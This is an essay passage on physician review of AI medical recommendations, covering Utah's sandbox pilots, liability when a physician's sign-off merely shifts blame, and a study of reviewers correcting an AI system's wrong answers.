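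In Utah's newer pilots, the review is better matched to the recommendations. Nolla Health's system prescribes only eight acne creams and gels. A physician checks prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients (about 12 per drug), and a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. In another pilot, licensed physical therapists will check AI-written exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The company running that pilot needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight.

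### When review only shifts the blame

A hospital or a software maker can use point-of-care review to protect itself from liability. The physician clicks "accept" and her name goes on the order. If the patient comes to harm, the record shows that a qualified person approved the recommendation, even if she had neither the time nor the knowledge to find the error.

In Utah's later phases, for example, a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber when the AI decides alone, according to Drug Topics (2026). The company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considers the agreement unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient, TechTarget reports. According to the state's slides, it has since made the liability terms clearer.

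Physicians' review of CORA's answers lowered accuracy compared with accepting every answer, which seems to strengthen the objection. But that comparison counts all errors equally. Replacing one good antibiotic with another does far less harm than letting a fatal dose through, so a review that lowers average accuracy could still prevent deaths. The physicians ended with the correct answer in 31 of the 92 cases in which CORA was wrong. At the bedside, a physician can also gather new facts about the patient, which an exam question doesn't allow.

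These replies justify review only when the clinician can carry it out, so they don't justify asking a general physician to approve a dialysis dose she can't check. For each domain on its list, the hospital should write down which errors it expects the reviewer to catch. At three in the morning, the general physician can reasonably confirm that the assistant has the right patient, that he isn't allergic to the drug, and that his record lists everything he takes. A nephrologist and a renal pharmacist should have set the dose limits in the software beforehand, and the hospital should accept responsibility if those limits are wrong.
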